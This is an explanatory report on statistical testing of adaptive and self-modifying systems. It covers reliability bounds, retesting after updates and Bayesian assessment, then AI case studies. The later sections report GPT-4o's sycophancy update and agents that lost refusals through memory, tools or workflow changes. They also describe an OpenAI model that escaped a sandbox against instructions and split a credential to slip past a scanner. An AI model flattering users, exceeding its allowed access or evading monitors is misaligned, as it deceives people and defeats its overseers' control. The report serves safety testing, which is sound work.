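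The third application was a system that routes cars through a simulated city and is meant to steer them away from overloaded streets. Mandrioli and Maggio ran 300 tests with this adaptation and 300 without, varying the number of cars, their journeys and the drivers' preferences. Trips took 3.02 times as long as on empty roads in the worst test with adaptation, and 3.06 times as long in the worst test without it. The researchers conclude that the city should look for a different solution. This goes further than the evidence, since each figure comes from a single extreme test and the strategy might still have improved ordinary days.

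Each routing test lasted 1,000 time steps. Mandrioli and Maggio state that the bounds no longer apply if the street network or the test length changes. The 300 tests therefore don't cover behavior the system may learn after its first 1,000 steps.

### What dependent tests do to the bound

Lee and Böhme's correction deals with pieces of code that turn up together in one run. A more serious problem arises when one run's result depends on the previous one's, because (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability of a clean record only if the runs are independent.

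*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists reasons why failures come in clusters. A car may drive into conditions that cause a series of mistakes. An initial failure may corrupt a program's internal state, making the next run more likely to fail. The surroundings may become steadily more demanding.

The simplest case is repetition. Suppose a tester has recordings of 30 days of traffic and replays each one ten times with trivial changes. If the frozen signal always reacts to the same recording in the same way, the 300 runs provide no more information than 30 runs, so the bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

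In the model that Salako and Zhao build on, the chance that a run fails depends on whether the previous run failed. Let λ be the chance that a failure follows a failure. A clean record of n runs then has the probability

(1 − p) × (1 − p(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹,

and for small p the bound becomes approximately 3 ÷ (n × (1 − λ)). If λ is 0.9, failures come in spells of ten on average. For the same failure probability, a spell begins only a tenth as often as an isolated failure would occur, so it is easier for 300 runs to miss them all. The bound rises from 1 to about 9 per cent.

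Salako and Zhao show that assuming independence does not always make a claim too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a clean record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A system with a clean record may still have failures that come in long spells, none of which began during the tests, while a few isolated failures are evidence against such spells. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can become less confident as clean runs accumulate. Their conservative Bayesian method deals with this by assuming the least favourable prior beliefs that fit the available evidence.

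Testers can reduce the dependence by drawing new conditions for each run and restoring the starting state between runs. For systems that run continuously, Mandrioli and Maggio suggest leaving a delay between tests. This helps only if the earlier test's influence fades during the delay, which may never happen in a system that stores what it learns.

### Untested situations and unnoticed failures

The bound applies to the mix of situations in the tests, and real use may differ. Suppose that a share u of real situations never occurs in the simulator, because it does not model football matches, for instance. The system could fail in all of them, so the tester can only conclude that

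p ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u.

If u is 2 per cent, 300 clean runs give a bound of about 3 per cent, and a million clean runs still give about 2 per cent, because more tests reduce only the first term.

An untested situation can be risky even when it lies between tested ones. Mandrioli and Maggio imagine a company that tests the video encoder for cameras of every common resolution except 1080P and later buys 1080P cameras. For the learning strategy, the worst frame-size excess was 25,153 bytes at the other resolutions and 35,190 bytes at 1080P. After testing higher and lower resolutions, the company would have had reason to think it was safe. Mandrioli and Maggio also point out that testers have to describe the same conditions that engineers could not foresee when they chose an adaptive system.

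A pass criterion that misses failures weakens the bound in a similar way. If it detects each failure with probability d, then 3/n bounds only the rate of detected failures, and the bound on the rate of all failures is 3 ÷ (n × d). A criterion that misses half of them doubles the bound. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, the tests put no limit on that kind. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests, which may not hold if the system can recognise a test.

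### Small probabilities and many uses

Suppose 30,000 clean runs put an upper bound of 0.01 per cent a day on a signal's failure probability. If the true probability is just under that bound, a single signal will fail about once every 27 years on average. A city with 500 such signals has 182,500 signal-days a year, so it should expect about 18 failures annually, and a year without any would be extremely unlikely.

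After n tests with no failures, the expected number of failures in N uses may be as high as 3N/n. To bring this below one, the tester needs more than three times as many clean tests as there will be uses. An online service that handles a billion requests a day could pass 30,000 tests and still fail 100,000 times a day.

How serious the remaining risk is depends on how much harm a failure would do, which can't be learned from tests that found no failures. The people responsible therefore have to estimate that harm separately, then use the estimate and the number of uses to set the highest acceptable failure probability, ideally before they decide how many tests to run.

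## Do old test results still count after the system has changed?

The 3/n bound applies only to the version that passed the tests. It assumes that the failure probability p is the same for all n runs, and p may be different after the system changes. Suppose the makers of the frozen traffic signal let it learn for one night, and one entry in its table changes. In one traffic situation, the signal now keeps the main road green instead of switching to the side road. The new table may fail on every day when that situation arises, and the 3,000 simulated days that the old table passed cannot rule this out.

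*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves something similar about AI agents that modify themselves around a fixed language model. It constructs two agents that start identical, go through the same tests and adopt the same first update, which improves both. After that, only one of them ever improves again. The proof concerns later gains rather than failures, and it assumes that nothing restricts the updates.

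### Dividing a test budget among versions

A tester who runs one version 3,000 times and sees no failure can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure probability is below 0.1 per cent. If the 3,000 runs are instead split across ten versions, 300 each, again with no failures, the bound for each version is 1 per cent.

The 3,000 clean runs together still support a bound of 0.1 per cent on the average failure probability of the ten versions, because the chance that every run passes depends on the sum of their failure probabilities. But the average would also be 0.1 per cent if nine versions were perfect and the tenth, which may be the one now in service, failed on 1 per cent of days. Restoring the bound of 0.1 per cent for every version takes 3,000 clean runs of each, or 30,000 in total.

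### How often to retest

At five minutes a run, 3,000 runs take one computer a little over ten days. If a system updated itself every night, eleven computers could finish testing each version before the next one arrived. The learning signal corrects its table after every decision, which makes more than 8,000 versions a day, so no version lasts long enough for a single test. To test each version, its makers would have to let a copy learn, install the accumulated changes at intervals, and keep the table frozen in between.

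The makers of an adaptive traffic signal can sometimes postpone a full retest by working out how much its table of preferred actions has changed. On the same day's traffic, the old and new tables produce identical behaviour until the signal meets a situation in which they prefer different actions. The new failure probability therefore cannot exceed the old one plus the share of days on which the old version meets such a situation. If the old bound is 0.1 per cent and these situations arise on at most 0.4 per cent of days, the new bound is 0.5 per cent. The makers can retest when the bound exceeds the highest risk they accept. The method works only if they can see every changed preference in the table and the traffic stays the same. A neural network has no such table, and a small update may alter its choices in many situations at once.

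When a system fails during a test series, testers may fix the fault, discard the earlier results and start again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to count the failure and the earlier successes, and to assume that the repair changed nothing. With the classical bound, which rule is stricter depends on when the failure occurred. If the target is 1 per cent and the system failed on run 20, keeping the earlier results requires 450 more runs (470 in all), while starting again requires 300. If it failed on run 290, keeping them requires only 180 more, so starting again is stricter. Neither rule protects against a repair that made the system worse.

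### Many small approvals

Errors also accumulate over a long series of tests. If a bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, on average one in every twenty bad versions that a system proposes will get through. *SGM* (2025) describes a "Statistical Gödel Machine" that adopts a change to itself only after a statistical test. To limit the accumulated error, it sets one error budget for the whole series, and the parts used by individual tests never add up to more than that budget.

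For example, if the total is 5 per cent and the k-th version uses a share of 1 ÷ (k × (k + 1)) (a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on), then supporting a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,700 clean runs for the first version, 7,700 for the tenth and 12,200 for the hundredth. The guarantee covers only changes that go through the test. *SGM* notes that its premises need reconsidering if the system's state changes in any other way. The learning signal's state does change in another way, with every decision.

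*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also divides an error budget among updates and adds a correction because an update can change the conditions in which the system works. For example, a traffic signal that clears the main road faster may attract more drivers to that road. The paper takes its statistical components from published work but does not prove that the combination is safe.

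Many useful updates make a system simpler rather than better, so a tester may ask only that an update be *not noticeably worse*. *Sports Agent* (2026), a system that answers questions about sports data and revises itself in rounds, applies this standard when it merges or removes components. It replays a fixed set of test cases and accepts the simpler version if the score has fallen by no more than a set tolerance. New behaviour has to raise the score by more than the measurement noise.

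If a rule allows each update to lower performance by one percentage point, ten updates that meet the rule can lower it by ten. Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated several rules for approving updates and found that bio-creep was frequent under the simple ones. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the latest would expose this drift, but not a loss that the score doesn't measure. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a series of accepted updates can raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls.

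### Conservative Bayesian inference for one version

Retesting every version from scratch doesn't use what engineers know about the system. A *Bayesian* calculation can include that knowledge. It starts with a *prior*, which is how probable each failure rate seemed before the tests, and updates it with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

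In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only a partial prior. They apply it to the claim RAND examined, that driverless cars are no more deadly than human drivers.

The assessor begins with beliefs that evidence can support. In the example, the makers aim for a death rate ε that is a hundred times lower than the human rate p. Simulations and checks of the car's safety mechanisms make the assessor 90 per cent confident that the car meets this goal (θ = 0.9). The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre may burst however good the software is.

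Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the car after the test miles. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a record without deaths, this prior contains only two possible death rates. It puts 90 per cent of the probability at the goal ε, because that is the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 10 per cent just above the human rate p, because a car with that rate is the most likely of the too-dangerous cars to drive n miles without a death.

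Bayes' rule then multiplies each probability by the chance of a clean record at that rate:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

After 69 million clean miles, the weight on the car being good falls from 0.9 to 0.893, and the weight on it being bad falls from 0.1 to 0.047. Confidence that the car is good is therefore 0.893 ÷ (0.893 + 0.047), or 95 per cent.

The car needs a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles because the assessor already had good reason to trust it. If θ is 10 per cent instead of 90, it needs 476 million miles. Provided the starting beliefs are sound, the 95 per cent here is the probability that this car is safe enough, which a classical confidence level does not give.

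However many miles the system drives without a failure, they cannot support a bound lower than the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the least confidence in a bound does not give the highest average failure rate, so an assessor who uses it to find the worst-case average will be too optimistic.

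### Linking the rates before and after a change

Now suppose the makers replace version A, which has driven 69 million clean miles, with version B. Zhao and colleagues add one more belief, the assessor's confidence φ that B's death rate is no higher than A's. The worst prior that fits all the beliefs now contains three possibilities. These are the shares before and after counting A's miles:

| Possibility | φ = 0.99, before | φ = 0.99, after | φ = 0.8, before | φ = 0.8, after |
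|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both just meet the goal | 89% | 93.9% | 70% | 73.8% |
| A and B are both slightly worse than human drivers | 10% | 5.0% | 10% | 5.0% |
| A is almost perfect, B is slightly worse than human drivers | 1% | 1.1% | 20% | 21.2% |

A's clean record halves the probability that both versions are bad. It doesn't reduce the probability that A was excellent and the change made B bad, because an excellent A would also have had a clean record. Only miles driven with B can reduce that probability.

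Zhao and colleagues calculate that reaching 95 per cent confidence in B requires no miles of testing on B if φ is 1, about 19 million if φ is 0.99, and around 170 million if φ is 0.8. The last figure is more than the 69 million miles required for A. An assessor who was 90 per cent confident that B met the goal could test it from scratch in 69 million miles, but here the assessor has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A.

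When φ is 0.8, a very long clean record for A eventually increases the number of miles B needs, because it suggests that A was almost perfect and so B could more easily be worse. When φ is 0.99, their formula requires no miles for B once A has driven about 93 million. The assessor would then be relying on that value of φ to release an untested version.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a car that stays the same while its surroundings change from winter to summer. They assume 80 per cent confidence, in each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 traffic scenarios. They set φ at 0.9 because dangerous conditions make up 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones. They test the claim that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

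They calculate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so an old test counts for about an eighth of a new one on average. The benefit of adding more winter scenarios levels off, because no amount of winter driving can remove the doubt about whether summer is worse. They leave changes to the system itself to future work. Those changes are harder to judge, because weather records can show that summer has fewer wet roads, but no comparable record shows that a new version makes fewer mistakes.

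The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They found that logs that count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. If the system changes, the log also has to record which version produced each result.

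### The assumption that nothing got worse

Undesired adaptation is a change for the worse, so φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, cannot be taken for granted in an adaptive system. After a deliberate repair, engineers can point to the lines they changed and explain why the rest of the program behaves as before. If a traffic signal that learns neglects the side road to get more cars across, its higher score is not evidence that the new version is at least as good as the old one, and the neglect may even be what raised the score.

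An assessor could try to base φ on experience with earlier updates. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one update in a hundred makes the system worse, the assessor would need about 300 updates, each tested well enough to show that it did no harm. Those updates would also have to resemble the next one, which may follow a month of traffic unlike any before it.

Confidence also falls over a series of updates. If each of a hundred updates has a 99 per cent chance of being harmless, and the updates are independent, the chance that none of them did harm is about 37 per cent. If they are not independent, it could be as low as zero, because the 1 per cent chances of harm may not overlap, in which case they add up to 100 per cent.

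Zhao and colleagues describe one argument for treating the failure rate as constant while a car's software learns. A simple safety mechanism that does not learn may prevent nearly all accidents, so the overall rate depends mainly on that mechanism. They call this a first approximation, because the mistakes that the safety mechanism has to catch change as the learning part changes.

### Testing what a system learns and forgets

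A tester can also directly examine a system's *plasticity*, which is its ability to adapt to conditions that differ from those of its training. The tester changes the surroundings, lets the system learn, and then tests it in both the new and the old conditions. *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) presents AlphaTest, a tool that does this.

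One of their tasks is CartPole, a simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. AlphaTest makes the cart or the pole heavier, for example, and lets the trained program continue learning for half of its original training time. The program has adapted if its average reward is at most 20 per cent below the reward that counts as solving the original task. AlphaTest then returns the adapted program to the original conditions. If its reward there is more than 5 per cent below that standard, it has *regressed*, meaning it learned the new task at the expense of the old one. Because learning is partly random, the tool repeats it three times for each set of conditions and uses the majority result.

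The *adaptation frontier* separates the conditions the program can adapt to from those it cannot. AlphaTest finds it by repeated halving. In an example from the paper, the original cart weighs 1.0 and the pole 0.1, and the program fails to adapt to a cart of 10.0 with a pole of 4.0. The tool moves the cart's weight halfway back, to 5.5, and the program adapts in only one of three attempts. It then moves the pole's weight halfway back, to 2.05, and the program adapts in two of three. The frontier lies between these last two points. The tool finds more of the frontier by repeating the search from other starting points, then infers the results for the remaining conditions from their neighbours.

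Two percentages summarise the result. The *adaptation volume* is the share of all conditions in the chosen range to which the program adapts. The *anti-regression volume* is the share of those conditions after which it can still do the original task. Biagiola and Tonella tested three common learning algorithms, known as PPO, DQN and SAC, on four simulated control tasks. These are the results for CartPole, with changes to the pole's length and the cart's friction, and for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill:

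| Task | Algorithm | Adaptation volume | Anti-regression volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PPO | 29% | 95% |
| CartPole | DQN | 27% | 76% |
| CartPole | SAC | 12% | 86% |
| MountainCar | PPO | 1.0% | 55% |
| MountainCar | DQN | 0.4% | 80% |
| MountainCar | SAC | 0.2% | 82% |

On MountainCar, PPO adapted to the widest range of conditions but lost the original skill after adapting to 45 per cent of them. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that DQN and SAC forgot less because they store earlier experiences and keep learning from them, which PPO does not do. On CartPole, PPO adapted most widely and forgot least, so adapting widely does not always mean forgetting more.

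More learning time increased both adaptation and regression. Doubling the time for the algorithm that had adapted least on each task raised the adaptation volume by 35 per cent on average and lowered the anti-regression volume by 10 per cent. How long a system may safely go on learning in service would therefore depend on the task. An assessor who knew the figures for PPO on MountainCar could hardly claim to be 99 per cent confident that the next adaptation would do no harm.

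Forgetting did not follow a simple pattern. After adapting to poles 1.2 to 1.76 long on a cart with little friction, DQN could no longer balance the original pole, which was 0.5 long. It adapted to the surrounding conditions without forgetting, so a tester who tried only those would have missed the problem.

This also casts doubt on one of AlphaTest's shortcuts. If the program adapts to difficult conditions without forgetting, AlphaTest skips all easier ones on the assumption that the result would be the same, which cut the learning sessions by 43 to 95 per cent. The assumption is reasonable for adaptation, since a program that can handle a very heavy cart can usually handle a slightly heavy one, but the islands show that it is less reliable for forgetting.

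The experiments covered small simulated tasks and one change at a time, whereas a system in service goes through many changes in succession. They also judged success by the reward, so a learning traffic signal that adapted to heavier traffic by no longer serving the side road would count as a success. AlphaTest lets users write their own conditions, so a tester could instead require that no driver wait longer than five minutes, both in the new traffic and after the old traffic returns.

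## What undesired adaptation have tests missed in AI systems?

The programs that AlphaTest examined forgot their skills in a simulator, where the researchers were looking for forgetting. Other AI systems have gone wrong in use, after their developers had tested them. Three examples are Microsoft's chatbot Tay and an update to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which were both public, and a model that OpenAI used only internally. Researchers have also studied the problem in experiments with AI agents that learn from their own work.

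### Tay, 2016

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated a good-natured young American woman, and its website promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours it was repeating racist and political provocations, and then it began producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

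Lee wrote in his apology that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. The tests had therefore left out a kind of user who was common on the first day.

Schumann and Taramarcaz give the chatbot Tay as an example of undesired adaptation. The term fits the posts that Tay composed itself, but not its parroting, since a program could repeat whatever it reads without adapting. Their other example, Amazon's recruiting tool, fits less well, because they report that its developers trained it on records of former applicants before anyone used it.

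A better test of the same size would probably have caught Tay's failure. The failure took only hours to develop and needed no rare coincidence, so a few testers could have produced it by spending a day trying to teach the chatbot slurs.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that the model told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

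OpenAI collected users' reactions to GPT-4o, trained the model with them and released the result. The model did not retrain itself while people used it, so it was not self-adaptive in Gabor and colleagues' sense. But the model, its users and OpenAI's training process formed a loop in which past answers shaped later ones.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

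Changing the weights of reward signals can favour flattery even if nobody intends it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90 per cent of the reward and user approval for the rest, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal counts for only 60 per cent, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68.

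The update went through four kinds of check:

- On sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, the results "generally looked good".
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.
- In a trial with a small number of users, known as an A/B test, people seemed to like the new model.
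- Some expert testers who spent time with the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the formal checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The measurements were good but testers had doubts, and OpenAI chose to launch the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

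Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. The A/B test was also weak because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that OpenAI had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery could be expected to do well. Gabor and colleagues' advice to keep the final tests separate from the training data applies here too.

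More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the pass criterion did not cover flattery. A small test that checked for it probably would have caught the failure. A tester could ask for an opinion on a weak business plan twice, once as its author and once as a stranger, and compare the answers. If only one in ten such comparisons revealed flattery, 30 comparisons would have had a 96 per cent chance of detecting at least one case. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

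### Misevolution in self-evolving agents

A *self-evolving agent* is an AI agent that updates its own model, memory, tools or workflow from experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it *misevolution* when these updates lead to undesirable or harmful results. They studied each of the four kinds of update separately, using methods that other researchers had developed to improve performance. They ran safety tests, mostly before and after the agent evolved.

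In the Absolute Zero method, a language model sets itself coding problems, solves them, checks the solutions by running the code and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after this training, each on up to four sets of harmful requests. The share of safe answers or refusals fell in all 14 comparisons. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the smallest model's share of safe answers fell from 64.0 to 59.5 per cent. That loss of 18 answers could be chance, but a fall in all 14 comparisons is hard to explain that way. The largest drop was in one coding model's refusals to write malicious code, from 31.3 to 0.6 per cent.

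The self-made training problems contained nothing harmful. The starting model scored 70.5 per cent on HarmBench. Its score fell to 63.5 per cent after the original method, and to 52.25 per cent when the researchers instead trained the same starting model directly on the correct solutions. They suspect that training for task performance wears away earlier safety training, although they call this experiment preliminary.

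They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and practises on tasks built around its recent failures. The practice made it much better at ordinary tasks, but also raised the share of risky tasks in which it completed the unsafe action from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. For example, after the practice it inserted a horrific picture into a normal video to startle viewers, which it had previously refused to do.

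**Memory.** The researchers had a coding agent, built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder, work through 50 ordinary programming problems three times and write down the strategies it learned. These notes raised its success rate on the problems from 46 to 60 per cent. The researchers then gave the agent 160 requests for malicious code, first without the notes and then with them. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests (159) without the notes and 54.4 per cent (87) with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The remaining 25 per cent of requests made with the notes led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

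Besides the notes, the second condition added an instruction to use earlier experience to complete the current task, which may have made the agent more compliant by itself. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole memory arrangement, but not how much of that effect came from the stored strategies.

In a second memory test, the agent gave advice or customer service in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each of the 40 cases gave the agent records of which past actions had earned high satisfaction scores, then a new request. In one case, refunds had earned high scores, and the agent issued a refund when asked about the exchange policy. In another, an agent built on Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reassured a gunshot victim and suggested breathing deeply.

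None of the seven language models tested made an unsafe choice without memory, but with memory the average share of unsafe choices was 71.8 per cent. In one run, unsafe choices ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Another language model judged which choices were unsafe, and a check against human judges found at most two disagreements per model.

The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the agents had not learned the bad habits themselves. The prompt for the service cases also defined an interaction as successful if the customer's satisfaction reached 90. The test shows that agents will follow a misleading record, but it did not measure how often they would produce one.

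In a smaller experiment, a customer service agent built up its own memory from customers' ratings over 100 rounds, with language models playing both the agent and the customer. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent with ten requests. The results were stable until round 60, when they suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. The experiment covered only one scenario and used few test requests.

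**Tools.** An agent may write a small program for one task, store it and reuse it later. In one study, agents received 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, they first had to unpack an archive file, then another that might contain a path designed to reach files outside the intended folder. Across eight language models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. In about half of these, the stored tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. These figures do not show how much reuse added to the risk, because no agent did the second task without a stored tool.

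Agents may also adopt tools from the internet. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. The best model refused 7.3 per cent of them. An agent can make this mistake without having evolved, so testers could have found it with an ordinary test before the agent started learning.

**Workflow.** The program AFlow tried 20 rounds of changes to how an agent organised its work and kept the version that solved the most coding problems. This workflow produced three answers, then combined them or chose among them. It looked harmless and raised coding accuracy from 81.6 to 93.3 per cent, but refusals of malicious coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues found that the last step favoured detailed answers over cautious ones.

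Making three attempts may by itself explain part of the drop. If a model refuses each attempt independently 36.3 per cent of the time, it refuses all three only 0.363³ = 4.8 per cent of the time. But the attempts would resemble each other, because the researchers allowed the model little randomness, so the preference for detail probably also mattered.

### What the mitigations achieved

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each pathway. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training on 1,000 examples. They told the agent with a memory to treat its records as references, not rules, and to decide independently. They told the tool-building agent to assess each project's safety first. In the last step of the workflow, they added an instruction to avoid harmful answers.

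| Pathway | Measure | Before evolution | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Unsafe choices in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools | Refusals to package malicious projects (Qwen3-235B) | not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

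The memory instruction did not reduce performance, since the coding agent still solved 60 per cent of its problems, but it restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The result for tools looks best, but every project in that test was malicious, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The researchers call the workflow remedy a patch, because a person has to notice the dangerous step before writing an instruction for it. They also proposed scanning every new tool for vulnerabilities and checking it again on reuse, but did not test this.

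### Replications from 2026

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied driverless cars, tested the memory pathway in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using agents that gathered their own experience. The agents completed harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, stored what they had learned, and were then given harmful tasks. They carried out more of the harmful tasks after building up a memory than before, with all seven language models and on all three sets of harmful tasks.

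They also controlled for prompt length, since a longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. In the control condition, they removed the memories and lengthened the general instructions to match. These are the shares of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
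| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The increase therefore came from the memories, not from the length. According to Zhao and colleagues, a record of harmless tasks describes how to finish a job but never when to decline one, so retrieving it pushes the agent towards acting. Retrieving more records at a time made the effect stronger.

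Some of the increase in unsafe outcomes came from agents gaining skill rather than losing caution. In some cases where a memory turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one, the agent had previously failed only because it got the output format wrong. Such failures accounted for 39 per cent of these cases for Claude-4.5-Sonnet in the household tasks and 9 per cent in the web tasks.

The harmful behaviour rose early and did not return to its starting level in runs of up to 800 steps. Adding records of refusals to the memory limited it, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. An agent that learns from mixed experience may become too willing or too reluctant, depending on what it happens to encounter.

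*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studied agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills, and gave them both harmless and malicious tasks. In 17 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, learning increased the harm done on malicious tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills and 19 retrieved them in a new session, but only 15 caused harm in that session. A tester who looked only at behaviour in the new session would have missed the unsafe skills in the other six, which the agents might use later.

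The findings have thus held up with other agents, other memory methods and a better control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a general report on AI risks, also includes tests for memory and tool misevolution. All these results come from benchmarks, so they don't measure how often such agents cause harm in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited number of staff had been using under monitoring. OpenAI says that its existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour that appeared, and that it paused access as a result.

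In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to its internal messaging service, Slack, but the contest rules asked for submissions on GitHub, which is public. The model was running in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to block outside access. It searched for an hour, found a weakness, got out and submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at such barriers. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

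In another incident, the model found that other systems had solved its problem and tried to recover their private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, so the scanner never received it whole. The model stated, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

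Whether this counts as undesired adaptation depends on the period considered. OpenAI does not report that the model's weights changed during use. But within a single run, the model's next step depended on which earlier steps had failed, so when it was blocked, it looked for another route. OpenAI also found that its models remembered their instructions less well in long runs. The persistence may have been present from the start, in which case short tests missed a fixed trait that takes time to show.

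OpenAI built new tests from these incidents, trained the model to retain instructions and added a monitor that watches whole runs. It reports that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI itself judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI gives no counts or failure rates.

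### Poor tests, or a limit of testing?

Many of these systems were poorly tested, so we can learn little from their failures about what testing can do. This applies to Tay and GPT-4o, and also to the loss of refusals in Shao and colleagues' coding agent. The same 160 requests revealed that loss as soon as the researchers ran them again after the agent had learned. Repeating a test of the same size would also have revealed the failures of the new workflow and the self-trained models. The first results were unreliable because they predated the changes.

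A common defence of tests that missed a failure is that a better test is easy to design once the failure is known. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, which is true, though a company that has just missed something has a reason to stress it. The defence is weak for GPT-4o, because OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy and some of its testers had noticed something odd. It is stronger for the stored credential trick. A tester could have listed "gets round the scanner" as a failure, but would still have had to put the model in a situation where doing so was worthwhile.

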